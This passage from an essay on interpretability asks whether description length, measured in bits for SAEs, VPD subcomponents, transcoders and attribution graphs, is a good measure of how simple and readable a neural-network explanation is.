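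The argument for VPD's frequency penalty is about precision. Storing a subcomponent means rounding its numbers, and the rounding does a little harm on every token where the model needs that subcomponent. If the harm grows with the square of the rounding error, a subcomponent needed four times as often must be stored with one more bit per number to keep the total harm the same. The precision therefore grows like ½ log₂ S, where S is the number of tokens on which the model needs the subcomponent. Counting that precision once per use gives a total that grows like S log₂ S, the form of the penalty.

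The frequency penalty favours splitting a subcomponent that combines two unrelated mechanisms only because it counts the precision of the subcomponent's numbers at every use. If the model needs each mechanism on 500 tokens, then, ignoring constants, each number needs about 5 bits in the combined version and about 4.5 bits in each half of the split version. A recipient who gets the dictionary once would need 5 bits per number for the combined version but 9 for the two halves together. The penalty therefore suits a recipient who gets one input at a time. If the dictionary is sent only once, this argument is a reason to leave unrelated mechanisms merged.

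When Gao and colleagues count the bits needed to place the nonzero weights, they treat extra bits as extra freedom for the network, so for them a larger number is better. Widening the matrix in the earlier example to two million possible connections, with 1,000 still present, increases the number of bits needed to place them from 11,400 to about 12,400. The wider network's better predictions might offset the extra bits, but this count doesn't measure how much smaller its circuits are.

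### What the length depends on

The length depends heavily on how much error the explanation is allowed. Ayonrinde and colleagues acknowledge that their GPT-2 comparison is slightly unfair, because the SAE captures only 93% of the variance while the raw activations are exact. A dense code that could also lose 7% of the variance would need far fewer bits. For normally distributed numbers, the theoretical minimum is about 1.9 bits each, or roughly 1,500 bits for all 768, and less if the activations vary mostly along a few directions. Ignoring the order of the names shortens the SAE's message to about 1,100 bits. The SAE's message may still be shorter than the dense code, but most of the nearly fourfold saving disappears.

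In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) deal with this by keeping error and length separate. A scientist fitting noisy data has to balance the two, but an interpretability researcher has the network itself and can measure the error exactly. Gauderis and colleagues therefore look for the shortest explanation whose error stays below a user-set threshold, which applies to each part of the network as well as to its output. Bushnaq and colleagues instead suggest producing a range of explanations, from short and rough to long and accurate, by ranking subcomponents according to when they could be dropped.

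Description length also depends on the language used. The figure of 11,400 bits assumes that every set of 1,000 connections is equally likely. If each of 1,000 inputs connected only to its own counterpart, one sentence would describe all the connections. A language with words for common patterns makes some networks short to describe, and which ones depends on the patterns its designer chooses to name.

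Description length also depends on what the recipient already has. In the four-layer model that VPD decomposed, naming one of the 12,288 neurons takes 14 bits if the recipient has the network, while a new transcoder feature takes about 12,000 bits the first time it is used. This favours neurons, but if the bits for the network aren't counted, "run the network" is a very short description that explains every output with no error. Attribution graphs with frozen attention leave out the bits for the attention patterns. On a 30-token prompt, a head has 465 attention shares, so 12 heads at 7 bits per share would take about 39,000 bits, more than twice as many as one layer's active features on that prompt. A better code would shorten this, since most shares are close to zero.

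Bushnaq and colleagues ask which description a researcher should try to shorten. An SAE shortens the description of a network's activations, and VPD shortens the description of the weights the network uses on an input, but neither describes the computation. In their model, naming the 205 subcomponents needed on an average token takes about 1,400 bits, not counting the rules that connect them. The dictionary itself is long, since the live subcomponents contain roughly as many numbers as the 28 million weights they came from.

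### Whether the shortest description is readable

A short description of a network may not help a person understand it. Somebody could describe a language model by giving its training code, the name of its public dataset and the random seed. If training were exactly repeatable, this description would fit in a few pages and determine every weight, but it wouldn't explain how the network works. Description length also doesn't count the computation needed to use a description, which here means training the model again.

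Bushnaq and colleagues assume that graphs with longer descriptions tend to be harder to understand, and that explanations are easier to unify when the same components recur. Both assumptions are plausible, but the bit counts here don't show whether they hold for people. Gauderis and colleagues say that the complexity of an explanation depends on the reader's goals, prior knowledge and abilities, so it is hard to see how one number could suit every reader.

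Ayonrinde and colleagues also require *independent additivity*. A person should be able to understand each feature separately, and the explanation of several active features should be roughly the sum of their separate explanations. Otherwise a reader would have to consider combinations, and 32 active features have 496 pairs. An SAE's decoder meets this requirement because it adds up feature directions. The next layer may not, because one feature's effect there can depend on which others are active. Sparse connections would limit how many combinations a reader has to check, and that may be a better reason to want them than reducing description length.
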